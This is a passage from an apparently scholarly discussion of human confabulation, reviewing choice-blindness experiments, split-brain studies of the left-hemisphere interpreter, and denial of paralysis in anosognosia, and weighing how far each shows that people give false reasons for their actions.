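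Johansson and colleagues took this as a sign that explaining a swapped choice came naturally to most people. They also raised the more radical possibility that people routinely confabulate reasons for ordinary choices. The similarity in style only weakly supports this idea, because true and false explanations can sound the same. The explanations also averaged fewer than 40 characters, so the raters had little text to judge.

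Raters searched the explanations for reasons that could apply to only one of the two faces, and the researchers counted only those on which all the raters agreed. Some reasons fitted only the swapped face, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde woman. Such a reason cannot have led to the choice, so the explanation is false. Other reasons fitted only the original face, such as "because she smiled" when the participant was holding a picture of a solemn woman. In these cases, the participant seems to have remembered a real reason despite looking at the wrong face.

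Many explanations, such as "she has a nice face", would suit either woman. They may be confabulations or accurate accounts of the original choice. The trick therefore shows that some people gave false explanations, but not that everyone who let a swap pass did so.

### Jam, tea and moral opinions

Photographs of strangers are easy to confuse, and few people care which one they pick, so the Lund group tried the trick on other kinds of choice. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) set up a supermarket stand where 180 shoppers compared two jams and two teas. After choosing a favourite from each pair, shoppers were asked to taste or smell it again and say why they preferred it. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle, so the experimenter could secretly turn the chosen jar over and serve the rejected product from it.

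Each shopper had either their jam or their tea swapped, and about 14% noticed at the time. The figure rises to about a third when it includes shoppers who later said they had noticed and those who remarked that their favourite seemed stronger or sweeter the second time. This broader figure stayed below half even for the most dissimilar pairs, such as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam. Shoppers rated the products fairly easy to tell apart, giving the jams an average of 7.3 and the teas 8.0 on a scale where 10 meant "very easy".

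Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried to reverse people's moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. One statement was that the government ought to be forbidden from large-scale surveillance of email. The survey was on a clipboard, with some statements on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the board and uncovered statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed with a ban on surveillance now appeared to have agreed that the government should be free to do it. The experimenter then asked people to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

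Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, nearly always on the spot. They assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and did not suspect a trick. But 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once, according to raters who did not know what that view had been. Participants corrected reversals more often when they held strong opinions, but they still let 31% pass when they had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale.

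In a similar study, published in 2013, the researchers altered people's answers to a survey during a Swedish general election. The survey covered issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing parties. Scientific American reports that 92% of participants accepted and endorsed the altered answers. Almost half then said they would consider changing their vote, while ordinary polls put the share of swing voters at about 10%.

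These surveys are better evidence that opinions are flexible than that people misreport their reasons. A person who argues for email surveillance may make a good case without saying anything false about herself. Her mistake is presenting it as the reason for an answer she never gave. By contrast, the man who mentioned the earrings was wrong about what had drawn him to a face.

### Preferences that follow the swap

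Johansson (2013) describes an experiment in which people chose from the same pairs of faces a second time. They were now more likely to choose the faces they had initially rejected, and at the end they also rated those faces as more attractive when they saw them individually. If they had only pretended to accept the wrong option, they might have been expected to return to their first choice. In an earlier computer version of the task, described in Johansson's thesis, people took a surprise memory test after making all their choices. They tended to remember the swapped picture as the one they had originally preferred.

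Similar changes occur when two people choose together. In a doctoral thesis from Lund, *Observing and influencing preferences in real time*, Pärnamets (2015) asked pairs of people to agree on which of two faces would make the better flatmate. Pairs caught more swaps than individuals did (35% compared with 20%), but their later joint choices still changed after swaps.

These changes suggest, but do not prove, that many people took the swapped option to be their own. Olson and colleagues tried a version without deception, and people's attitudes changed even though they knew that the answers they were explaining were not their own. The researchers propose that one process depends on believing that the false answer is one's own, while a second depends only on explaining it. Through the second process, someone could notice a swap, make up a reason just to be agreeable, and talk themselves into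 the new preference.

A change of preference also affects whether the explanation is false. In *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019) consider whether people are wrong about what they chose or whether their choice has changed without their realising it. If the second interpretation is right, a woman who says she likes the dark-haired face for its hair may be giving a true reason for what she prefers now, but it would still be a false account of why she pointed to the blonde face a few seconds earlier.

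### People who noticed and said nothing

Choice-blindness experiments usually don't tell people to report errors, because that would reveal the trick. This makes it hard to distinguish people who fail to notice it from people who notice but don't say so. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (December 2025) describes two experiments that researchers at the University of Tübingen designed to tell these groups apart.

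In the first experiment, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs. For each pair, they chose the one they thought had scored higher for beauty in a photography competition. In eight trials, the computer then displayed the photograph they had rejected, and they had to explain why they had chosen it. They looked at it for five seconds before speaking, while a camera measured their pupils.

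Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers explained the swaps and gave everyone a sheet showing all 30 pairs. Participants then identified 84.45% of the swapped pairs, including 83% of those they had not reported during the experiment. About 90% of the pairs they picked were right, compared with about 27% expected from random picks, so they were not just guessing. Only 23 of the 328 swaps (7%) went unreported both during the experiment and afterwards.

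Ten of the 41 participants never reported a swap during the experiment. On a questionnaire, all ten said they had noticed swaps, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the wrong picture. Nine had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One participant looked surprised at the first two swaps and said something like "Huh? I did not choose that", but then explained the choice anyway.

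The Tübingen researchers write that these people "confabulated" reasons. They did not under the definition used here, because they knew the picture was not their choice. Most of them were not clearly lying either. They were closer to playing along with a game, because a participant who thinks the experimenter arranged the wrong picture has no reason to expect the experimenter to believe the story.

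Others kept quiet because they doubted themselves. Of 13 people who reported some swaps and explained why they had not reported others, 11 said they had thought they pressed the wrong key. Several participants also cared little about the choice, and one described it as "a 50:50 decision".

The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as the original card trick did. The 23 participants reported about 60% of the swaps as they happened, but they found the swapped faces much harder to identify later. They identified only 20 (29%) of the 68 swaps they had not reported.

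| Experiment | What people chose between | Swaps reported at the time | Swaps reported then or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces on cards | 13% | at most 26% |
| Hall and colleagues | Jams | 14% | 33% |
| Hall and colleagues | Teas | 14% | 32% |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral opinions | 41% | 47% |
| *Restoring sight in choice blindness* | Colour photographs | 56% | 92% |
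| *Restoring sight in choice blindness* | Black-and-white faces | 60% | 72% |

The final column for jams and teas also includes people who said only that the taste or smell had changed.

### How far the later identifications can be trusted

Telling people about the swaps before asking what they noticed can shape what they remember. Someone who missed a swap might look at the pair again, realise they much prefer the other picture, and infer that the computer switched them. They could then honestly "remember" having noticed. Noticing a later swap could also lead someone to reinterpret an earlier one. In the first Tübingen experiment, only 10 of the 41 people reported the first swap, but 31 identified it afterwards, when they had seen seven more swaps.

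This cannot account for the whole result in the first experiment. Before explaining anything, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything special, and 30 of the 41 mentioned the switched pictures, including people who had said nothing about them during the task.

The face experiment is harder to interpret because, in its memory test, participants identified only 53% of the swaps they had earlier reported aloud and wrongly picked about 9% of the pairs that had never been swapped. They also identified 20 of the 68 swaps they had not reported, which gives a rough estimate that they had noticed a little under half of those 68. This estimate assumes that people remember a swap they noticed silently as well as one they reported, and pick an unnoticed swap only as often as an unswapped pair. By the same calculation, participants noticed nearly all the unreported swaps for the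 colour photographs.

Either assumption could be wrong. Complaining aloud about a picture probably makes it easier to remember, so people may have noticed more of the swaps they said nothing about than the estimate suggests. If they worked out some of those swaps only afterwards, they noticed fewer at the time. The estimate is still useful because it shows that the rate of silent noticing could be higher than 29%, and that a substantial share of the swapped faces probably went unnoticed.

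The conditions in Tübingen also made swaps easier to catch than in the card trick. Participants looked at the swapped picture for five seconds before speaking, whereas those in Lund started explaining as soon as they picked up the card. The Tübingen participants also saw eight swaps instead of three, and anyone who notices one swap is likely to look out for more. An innocent explanation, such as a software error or a slip of the finger, is also more obvious for a wrong picture on a screen than for a wrong photograph that someone has just pointed to and picked up.

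The two groups also counted some answers differently. If a person holding the wrong picture gave an explanation that clearly referred to the original one, the Tübingen researchers counted this as reporting the swap. The Lund researchers counted such comments, for example "because she smiled" said of a solemn face, as explanations of swapped choices and treated them as truthful reports of the original reason. This difference would make the gap between the two groups' figures look somewhat larger than it is.

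### What a wider pupil can show

Pupils widen when people are surprised or aroused, so pupil size might reveal a reaction that a person does not mention. In both Tübingen experiments, pupils were wider on average after a swap than after an ordinary choice, including when people said nothing about the swap at the time. The researchers found no difference in pupil size between swaps people reported aloud and swaps they did not.

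Pupil size is a poor guide to any single trial. Using it alone, the researchers correctly classified trials as swapped or ordinary 65.5% of the time in the first experiment and 60.8% in the second. They could not predict better than chance which swaps a person would report.

A wider pupil can reflect mental effort, or implicit awareness of a swap that never becomes a conscious thought, so it does not show that someone consciously noticed the swap. A person with only implicit awareness could still explain the choice sincerely, unlike someone who consciously noticed.

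The best test would be the swaps that people neither reported at the time nor identified later. In the first experiment, the researchers had usable pupil measurements for only 16 of these, from 11 people, and could not establish whether pupils had widened. In the face experiment, pupils did widen for these swaps. People may have noticed them and later forgotten, as they forgot many of the swaps they had complained about, or they may have reacted without ever realising that the face was wrong. The pupil measurements fit both explanations.

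Pärnamets and colleagues had already studied pupil size during choice blindness and reached the opposite conclusion. An early version of the work appears in Pärnamets's thesis. Seventy-six people made 36 choices between faces on a screen, with eight swaps, and explained each choice by selecting a facial feature or the option that they preferred the other face. They detected 59% of the swaps. When they did, they responded faster, their pupils were wider, and they looked less at the face and more at the list of answers. Pärnamets argued that these differences would be hard to explain if people had noticed every swap and merely kept quiet about some.

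In the 2023 version of the study, people's pupils also widened during unreported swaps, though less than during reported ones. Pärnamets and colleagues attributed this to mental effort and concluded that people were unaware of these swaps. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* objects that the study had no memory test, so people may have noticed some of the unreported swaps and missed others. That mixture would produce the intermediate pupil response that Pärnamets and colleagues found.

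The Tübingen researchers found no such difference between reported and unreported swaps, but they acknowledge that they may have had too few trials to detect one. Together, the pupil studies suggest that people probably noticed some of the unreported swaps but not all, though they don't show how many people noticed.

### The Lund group's case that people were sincere

The Lund researchers had considered from the start that participants might notice the swap and say nothing. In the 2005 interviews, they first asked what people thought of the experiment and whether anything had seemed odd. They then described an experiment with secretly swapped faces and asked whether people would notice such a swap. Of those who had shown no sign of noticing, 84% said they would. Many were surprised, and some disbelieving, when they learned that it had just happened to them. This is good evidence that they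 were sincere, since anyone quietly playing along would have had to fake both the prediction and the surprise.

The general questions are less useful. Johansson and colleagues report that they would have recorded only one later detection if they had stopped after asking whether anything was odd. But people often don't mention swaps they have noticed. In the second Tübingen experiment, 22 of the 23 participants complained about at least one swap during the task. When the researchers later asked whether they had noticed anything special, only 11 of the 20 who answered mentioned the swaps.

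Hall and colleagues gave two further arguments that shoppers in the jam and tea study had missed the swap. First, they waited until they had revealed the swap to ask shoppers whether they had noticed it, when shoppers had a reason to say yes to avoid looking foolish. But saying yes also meant admitting that they had just invented a reason for liking the wrong jam, so shoppers had a reason to say no as well. Second, shoppers who had not reported a swap were as confident in their choice as shoppers whose jars had not been turned over, and the researchers argued that unspoken doubts would have lowered confidence. But a shopper who noticed the swap might have been rating her confidence in her original choice, which the swap gave her no reason to doubt.

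Another result from the supermarket suggests that what people report can differ from what they notice. Half of the shoppers knew they would take their favourite home as a gift, which the researchers expected to make them more attentive. The gift made no difference for jam, but for tea, these shoppers reported only 19.6% of the swaps, compared with 46.3% among those who expected no gift. Hall and colleagues suggest that the gift may have made people more obliging and less willing to complain about swaps they noticed, or that shoppers without a gift claimed to notice swaps they had missed. They favour the second explanation.

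### Politeness, trust and indifference

Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, tested whether people report fewer swaps when they trust the experimenter. In their first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer, and three of the 15 trials included a swap. Students explained each choice by clicking one of several buttons, including one that read "I chose the other card". After the first swap, some students saw a fake Windows error message. An actor playing a researcher then came to fix it, appearing either skilled or incompetent.

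Of the students who had met the incompetent researcher, 44% reported the next swap, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the third swap, the difference was no longer statistically clear. In a second experiment, an actor in the waiting room praised or criticised the laboratory before the task began. The first swap was reported by 25% of students who had heard the criticism and none of those who had heard the praise. In an online experiment, 442 people read a welcome message that described the researchers as experienced or inexperienced. The effect was in the same direction but smaller.

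The faces were the same whichever researcher the students met, so some of those who said nothing probably had enough information to object. Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces an uncertain feeling that something is wrong, which people report only if it is strong enough, and that trust in the experimenter raises how strong it must be. This may be because people think a mistake is unlikely, or because pointing one out feels rude. Marchant and colleagues lean towards the first explanation but cannot exclude the second.

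A student who thinks the face looks wrong but assumes she is misremembering trusts the experimenter over her own memory. If she then says that she chose the face for its eyes, she believes her explanation, which is a confabulation. A student who is sure the face is wrong but gives the same explanation to avoid embarrassing the researcher is insincere, because she doesn't believe it.

Politeness as a personality trait does not seem to explain much, since studies have mostly found no link between missed swaps and how compliant people are or how much they want to make a good impression. The way researchers question people has a larger effect. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Petitmengin and colleagues in which detection rose from 33% to 80% when people took part in an "elicitation interview", a guided conversation about their experience of making the choice. At least some of the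 blindness therefore comes from how little people ordinarily attend to such choices.

Indifference also plays a part. In both Tübingen experiments, people were more likely to report a swap when they had been confident in their choice. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites research by Somerville and McGowan in which children caught about 85% of swaps between familiar chocolate brands. It also cites *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), in which people were more likely to notice changes to political views they held strongly. But *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) reports that making a choice personally relevant did not improve detection, and neither did paying people in Tübingen. Indifference may explain why a person accepts the other picture, but not why they then credit the choice to a feature that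 the original picture lacked.

### How much of the effect is confabulation

How often people fail to notice a swap depends heavily on what they are choosing between. With colour photographs on a screen, participants later identified more than four-fifths of the swaps they had not reported, so they had noticed most of them and said nothing. The reasons they gave for choosing the swapped photographs are therefore poor evidence of confabulation. With black-and-white faces, the later identifications suggest, as a rough estimate, that people missed about half of the unreported swaps.

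Confabulation is probably the main explanation for the card trick results. After hearing how the trick worked and being encouraged to point out any suspicious photographs, participants identified at most about one in seven of the swaps they had not reported earlier. Many were astonished that there had been any swaps. Some had given reasons that applied only to the face they had not chosen. A few people could have noticed the swaps but said nothing, which could account for all three observations in their case, but it is hard to believe that most did.

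In the 2005 experiment, people did not report 87% of the swaps at the time, but this figure overstates how often they confabulated. It includes swaps that people noticed but were too polite or too unsure to mention, and explanations such as "a nice face" that may have been true of the original choice. It may also include people who changed their minds. An experimenter could separate these cases by repeating the card trick and promising people money for every mistake they point out, so that speaking up no longer feels like an accusation. People who still explained the wrong photograph would be giving up money to do so, which would be much stronger evidence that they believed what they said.

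## Split-brain patients and the left-hemisphere interpreter

The card trick can show that a person's stated reason is false, but not what the true reason is. Experiments on "split-brain" patients can show both, because the experimenter supplies the true reason and chooses which half of the brain receives it. These patients have severe epilepsy that other treatments failed to control. To stop seizures from spreading, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, a band of more than 200 million nerve fibres connecting the brain's two hemispheres. Afterwards, patients hold ordinary conversations, keep their friends and say they feel unchanged. The effects of the operation appear mainly in laboratory tests.

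### How a picture can reach only one hemisphere

Each eye sees both halves of a scene, but the nerves behind the eyes sort the image by side, as Macmillan's *Our Divided Brain* explains. Anything to the left of the point a person is looking at goes to the right hemisphere, and anything to the right goes to the left hemisphere. In a healthy brain, the corpus callosum then passes the information between the hemispheres. In a split-brain patient, a picture shown on one side largely stays in one hemisphere if it disappears before the patient can look towards it. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, sat their patient about a metre from a screen, asked him to stare at a dot, and showed words to one side of it for 100 to 150 milliseconds.

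Each hemisphere also controls the fine movements of the opposite hand, although both can move either upper arm. In most people, only the left hemisphere produces speech. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, who began testing these patients in the 1960s, describes the result in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). Patients could describe a picture shown on the right. When the same picture appeared on the left, they said they saw nothing, but they could easily point to a similar object.

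### The chicken claw and the snow scene

The best-known case is that of P.S., a boy who had the operation in January 1976. Gazzaniga and his colleague Joseph LeDoux gave him the following test:

1. P.S. looks at the centre of a screen. A chicken claw appears on the right, so it reaches his left hemisphere. A snow scene appears on the left at the same moment and reaches his right hemisphere.
2. He looks over a set of small pictures and, with each hand, points to one that goes with what he has just seen.
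3. His right hand, under the control of the left hemisphere, points to a chicken. His left hand, under the control of the right hemisphere, points to a shovel.
4. The experimenter asks why he chose those two pictures.
5. P.S. answers that the claw goes with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The first half of this answer is true, but the second half is false. P.S. pointed to the shovel with his left hand because of the snow, but he was speaking from his left hemisphere, which had received only the image of the claw. He could also see both hands and the pictures they were pointing to, and a dirty chicken shed connects the claw, the chicken and the shovel. Gazzaniga and LeDoux thought that a left-hemisphere process, which they called the *interpreter*, makes up such explanations.

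In these cases, the speaker is the whole patient, minus the disconnected right hemisphere. Discussions can make the left hemisphere sound like a small person who watches the hands and talks about them, but Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016) point out in *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism* that this is shorthand.

An experimenter can also show the right hemisphere an instruction. A psychology textbook from Macmillan Learning (2024) describes a patient who starts walking after the word "Walk" appears on the left. Asked why, the patient says, "I'm going into the house to get a Coke." Marinsek and Gazzaniga describe a patient who stood up after seeing a command to do so and explained that he was thirsty and wanted a drink. He may well have been thirsty, but he stood up because of the command.

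Few other studies of self-explanation show the true cause so clearly. With P.S., the experimenters supplied the cause, knew which hemisphere had received it, and watched the hand controlled by that hemisphere make the matching choice.

### What P.S. knew when he answered

Other tests on P.S. show how little he could say about what reached his right hemisphere. LeDoux and colleagues asked him questions aloud but replaced the key words with "blank", then showed the missing words on the left of the screen. P.S. could not name these words, but he could still answer the questions by arranging Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand. When asked what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", though in conversation he usually said he wanted to be a draftsman.

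A speaker can therefore be unaware of the true reason for an action while another part of the same brain has that information. This is strong evidence that P.S. was not concealing his reason, since he could not deliberately withhold a snow scene that he had no way of putting into words.

The evidence that P.S. believed what he said about the chicken shed is weaker. People who realise that they don't know why they did something can still offer a guess. Gazzaniga recalled in MPR News' *The roots of consciousness* that he had asked the question "sort of confrontationally", and "Why did you do that?" presupposes that P.S. had a reason. Gazzaniga wrote in Scientific American that the explanation came "quick as a flash", which shows that P.S. was fluent, but people can also guess quickly.

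Other patients' answers do not always sound like confident claims about a cause. Marinsek and Gazzaniga mention L.B., who was rating pictures with his left hand and gave three thumbs-down in a row. Asked about the third, he said, "Guess I'm antisocial." Another patient drew a smiling face after "smile" appeared to his right hemisphere and "face" to his left. Asked why, he replied, "What do you want, a sad face?" This retort makes no clear claim about why he drew the smile.

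Some patients disown what the left hand does instead of explaining it. One of the earliest patients was opening a door with her right hand while her left hand pushed to close it. She said that the muscles on her left side did not coordinate well with the rest of her body. Marinsek and Gazzaniga note that the literature contains many similar remarks, so patients do not invent a purpose for every movement they did not plan.

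Accounts of these demonstrations often stress that the patient did not say "I don't know". The Macmillan textbook makes this point about the walking patient, and *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* makes it about the shovel. But a single episode cannot show how often patients did say it at other times. An experimenter could find out by running many trials, telling patients beforehand that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer, and asking how sure they are of each reason they give.

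### How completely the operation separates the hemispheres

P.S. might have known the true reason if the snow scene had reached his left hemisphere. Pinto and colleagues raised doubts about the separation between the hemispheres in *Split brain* (2017), a study of two patients whose brain scans confirmed a complete cut. As earlier research would predict, the patients could not compare pictures on opposite sides of their view. But they could report that something had appeared on either side, whether they answered in words or with either hand. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves a single consciousness.

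Gazzaniga and the neurologist Lukas Volz disagreed. In *Unifying control over the body*, Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) argue that two separate streams of consciousness could produce the same results, because information can get around the cut in several ways. Deeper parts of the brain, which surgeons leave intact, may carry rough information about an object's location. Either hemisphere can also guide either hand in simple pointing. And the hemispheres may use *cross-cueing*, in which one triggers a small movement, perhaps of the eyes or face, that the other can detect.

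L.B. used cross-cueing in a 1971 study by Gazzaniga and Hillyard. He could correctly name numbers from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but he took longer for larger numbers. He said he counted silently until one number "stood out". Anyone who recorded only his answers would have concluded that his left hemisphere had direct access to the numbers. Volz and colleagues criticize Pinto's team for not reporting how long patients took to answer aloud, because those times could have revealed similar cross-cueing.

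The hemispheres can also seem to combine information in the brain when it is actually combined outside it. A patient called J.W. saw "bow" with one hemisphere and "arrow" with the other, and drew a bow and arrow. Gazzaniga at first thought that J.W.'s brain had combined the two words. But when the words were "hot" and "dog", J.W. drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, and never a hot dog, because the two words were combined only on the paper.

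Researchers from both sides of the dispute later wrote a joint review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). They agreed that the evidence could not settle whether these patients have one consciousness or two. They also suggested that patients who reported seeing "nothing" on the left may have meant that they saw something but could not identify it. If this was true of P.S., he may have known that he had missed a picture, and so had good reason to doubt his own story about the shed.

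The shovel case depends on whether P.S. could have told the experimenter about the snow, not on how many streams of consciousness he had. The evidence is mixed but mostly favours the usual account. One of Pinto's patients was far better at matching pictures to words when the pictures appeared on the right. But de Haan and colleagues cite a 1994 study in which patients used the right hand to identify letters shown on the left, so the identity of simple things can sometimes reach the other hemisphere.

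Patients may also improve with time. *The Emergence of the Capacity to Name Left Visual Field Stimuli* (Baynes, Wessinger and colleagues, 1995) documents how J.W. gained the ability to name things on his left about 13 years after his operation. Discover points out that Pinto's patients had also had their surgery decades before the tests. P.S. chose the shovel within a few years of his operation, so he had had much less time to adapt. His answer is also evidence that he was unaware of the snow scene, because shovels go so naturally with snow that he would probably have mentioned it if he had had any inkling of it.

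### Experiments on the interpreter

P.S.'s story does not by itself show that the left hemisphere is especially good at making up explanations. In most patients the right hemisphere cannot speak, so the left may be the only one to give explanations just because it can talk. To find out whether the hemispheres differ in more than speech, researchers needed tasks that each could do without speaking.

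In one such task, a person guesses whether a light will appear at the top or the bottom of a screen. The light appears at the top 80% of the time, in random order. Someone who always guesses "top" will be right 80% of the time. But people usually look for a pattern and guess "top" on only about 80% of trials, which makes them right about 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 for the top, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for the bottom).

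Wolford, Miller and Gazzaniga published their split-brain version of this experiment in 2000, after Gazzaniga had described the main result in Scientific American. The right hemisphere settled on the more common answer, as rats do, while the left kept searching for a sequence. Patients asked to explain this search always had a theory, "no matter how outlandish".

In 1992, Phelps and Gazzaniga tested split-brain patients' memory by showing them a series of pictures that told an everyday story, such as a man getting up and going to work. The patients then looked at more pictures and indicated which ones they had seen before. They wrongly "recognised" many new pictures that fitted the story when using the left hemisphere, but were much more accurate when using the right.

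Both experiments support the idea that the left hemisphere is more likely to go beyond the information it receives. But looking for patterns in flashing lights and falsely recognising a picture differ from giving a false reason for one's own action. One process may produce all three, as Gazzaniga proposes, but these experiments do not establish that. The right hemisphere can also make connections. When one patient's right hemisphere received the words "fire" and "arm" in turn, the patient drew a rifle with the left hand.

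*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, a review of research on split-brain, brain-damaged and healthy people, proposes that the left hemisphere forms hypotheses to fill gaps in what a person knows, and that the right hemisphere checks them and rejects any that conflict with reality. P.S.'s operation kept the snow scene from the part of his brain that could speak. On this account, it may also have cut that part off from a process that would have rejected his explanation about the chicken shed.

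### From a few patients to everyone

Gazzaniga immediately extended his conclusion from the shovel experiment to healthy people. "And we realized — BOOM! — we do that all day long!" he told MPR News. The Michigan and Lund experiments, in which some healthy people gave false reasons for their choices, support a more modest version of this claim. The split-brain experiments add less support than their fame suggests.

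The small number of split-brain patients is one problem for this research. The University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) quotes Pinto as saying that they are "rapidly decreasing in numbers". Some surgeons cut only the corpus callosum, while others also cut smaller connections. All the patients had severe epilepsy, which may have changed how their brains developed.

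P.S. was unusual even among split-brain patients. His right hemisphere understood more language than any of the others' did at the time. He had severe convulsions at about the age of two, which doctors traced to the left side of his brain. LeDoux and colleagues warned that his case showed what can exist, "rather than what necessarily exists normally". Gazzaniga later acknowledged that the first three patients he studied had also been unusual, and that most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even very basic language. Most patients therefore could not take the "Walk" test, which requires reading the command with the right hemisphere.

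New findings on patients whose corpus callosum was only partly cut make the comparison with healthy people even harder. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* reports brain scans from a new group of adult patients. Activity in the two hemispheres was still fully coordinated in patients whose surgeons had left a small part of the corpus callosum intact at the back. Less than a centimetre of this tissue was enough, according to a symposium abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, writes that the discovery challenges decades of assumptions.

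According to an abstract on the same line of research from another Cognitive Neuroscience Society programme, a complete cut instead removed most of the usual coordination between the hemispheres, although some networks involved in sensation and movement still appeared to work together. Computer simulations presented at the society's 2025 meeting suggested that the deeper connections cannot support widespread communication on their own.

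These results fit the view that P.S. was cut off from what his right hemisphere had received. But if less than a centimetre of the corpus callosum can keep the hemispheres working together, Nisbett and Wilson's healthy shoppers had all the connection they needed. Information trapped in one hemisphere is therefore unlikely to explain why they missed the effect of position. Something else probably kept that effect out of their explanations, and split-brain experiments cannot show what it was.

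## Anosognosia, or patients who deny that they are paralysed

Some stroke patients insist that a paralysed arm works, even as it lies motionless on the bed and doctors tell them that it is paralysed. This denial of *hemiplegia*, or paralysis of one side of the body, is the best-studied form of anosognosia. The paralysis is usually on the left side, because the stroke was in the right hemisphere. The motionless arm is in plain view, unlike the pictures that split-brain patients usually cannot name, which reach only the right half of the brain.

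A doctor can show that the patient's claim is false by asking them to lift the paralysed arm. It is harder to find out whether the patient believes the claim, and whether their brain has registered the paralysis anyway.

### What patients say about the arm

The French neurologist Joseph Babinski named anosognosia in his 1914 report, *Contribution to the study of the mental disorders in hemiplegia*. *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke* (Azouvi and Peskine, 2012) quotes his account of a woman whose intellect and emotions seemed largely intact, but who never mentioned that her left side was almost completely paralysed. When asked to move her left arm, she stayed still and silent, "just as if the request concerned someone else". Babinski excluded patients with dementia, so general confusion could not explain the denials. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (Langer and Bogousslavsky,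 2025) reports that he also considered whether patients were pretending and concluded that they were not.

Langer and Bogousslavsky describe a conversation with another woman whose left side was paralysed. She insisted that her left fingers would move if she tried, and asked the doctor whether he had seen them move. She also suggested that he step aside so that her left leg would not kick him. After he repeatedly confronted her with the paralysis, she said, "Since you say you think I'm paralyzed I believe I am." When asked very soon afterwards whether she really believed this, she said "No".

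When doctors ask why the arm has not moved, some patients say they are too tired or not interested, and others mention a sprain or a fracture. These self-explanations are false, because brain damage paralysed the arm. They often draw on an ailment the patient really has or once had, much as the Korsakoff patient C described a job he had left thirty years earlier.

Estimates of the prevalence of anosognosia vary widely with how and when patients are tested. In the largest study listed by Azouvi and Peskine, of 566 stroke patients, it affected 36% of those with right-hemisphere damage and 9% of those with left-hemisphere damage. It often fades; in another group, the rate fell from 32% three days after the stroke to 18% after a week and 5% after six months. Anosognosia can also come and go within a day, and a patient may admit the weakness during an examination but deny it a few minutes later.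 Researchers who compare a patient's words with their behaviour therefore need to test both at about the same time, or they may mistake a change of mind for a contradiction.

### Why someone might not notice a paralysed arm

One group of theories starts from how people normally know that they are moving. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, set out the model behind these theories:

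1. A person intends to move, and the brain prepares a command to the muscles.
2. The brain uses a copy of this command to predict what the movement will feel like.
3. The person's awareness of moving depends mainly on this prediction.
4. A process called the *comparator* checks the prediction against the signals that come back from the body.
5. If they don't match, an error signal corrects the person's awareness.

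Berti and colleagues proposed in 2005 that anosognosia results from damage to the comparator. On this account, the patient intends to lift the arm and experiences lifting it, but the damaged comparator doesn't detect that the arm stayed still. In support, they reported damage to brain areas that help monitor movement. Heilman had earlier proposed that the patient never forms an intention to move, so the brain predicts no movement and finds no mismatch. This could explain why patients fail to discover the paralysis, but not why some say that they have just moved the arm.

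Recordings of muscle activity conflict on whether these patients intend to move the paralysed limb. In 1994, Gold and colleagues asked a patient to squeeze a device with his weak hand and found no activity in his chest muscles, although these muscles contracted when he used his good hand. This suggested that he did not intend to squeeze with the weak one. Berti and colleagues later found the opposite in another patient, whose upper back muscles became active on the paralysed side when she was asked to reach with that arm. They also questioned the earlier result because Gold's patient could still squeeze a little with the affected hand. Each result comes from a single patient with anosognosia.

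A second explanation is that patients unconsciously keep a catastrophe out of mind. Weinstein and Kahn, who developed this idea in the 1950s, interviewed relatives about what patients had been like before their illness. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2022) recounts their finding that patients with anosognosia had more often coped with problems by denying them. But relatives watching someone deny a paralysis may find it easier to remember earlier denials.

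The difference between left- and right-hemisphere strokes is a bigger problem for this theory. Discover's *The Brain That Misplaced Its Body* (1995) raises the question of why only people with right-hemisphere strokes should need protection from the truth. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because left-hemisphere strokes often damage language, so interviews may miss these patients' unawareness of their paralysis. *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* (2026) still treats this as a complication.

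Evidence from temporary paralysis also counts against motivated denial. Before epilepsy surgery, doctors can inject a barbiturate that temporarily disables one hemisphere. In a study that Azouvi and Peskine describe, 30 of 31 patients denied that their left side had been weak after a right-sided injection, and 15 of 31 denied that their right side had been weak after a left-sided injection. The weakness was brief and part of a planned medical test, so the patients had little apparent reason to protect themselves from knowing about it.

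Emotion may still play a part. Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014), in *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, studied its effect by praising or criticising patients. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, report that criticism such as "You are not doing well in this task" made patients more aware of their paralysis, while praise had no effect. If denial were simply a defence against distress, we might expect criticism to strengthen it.

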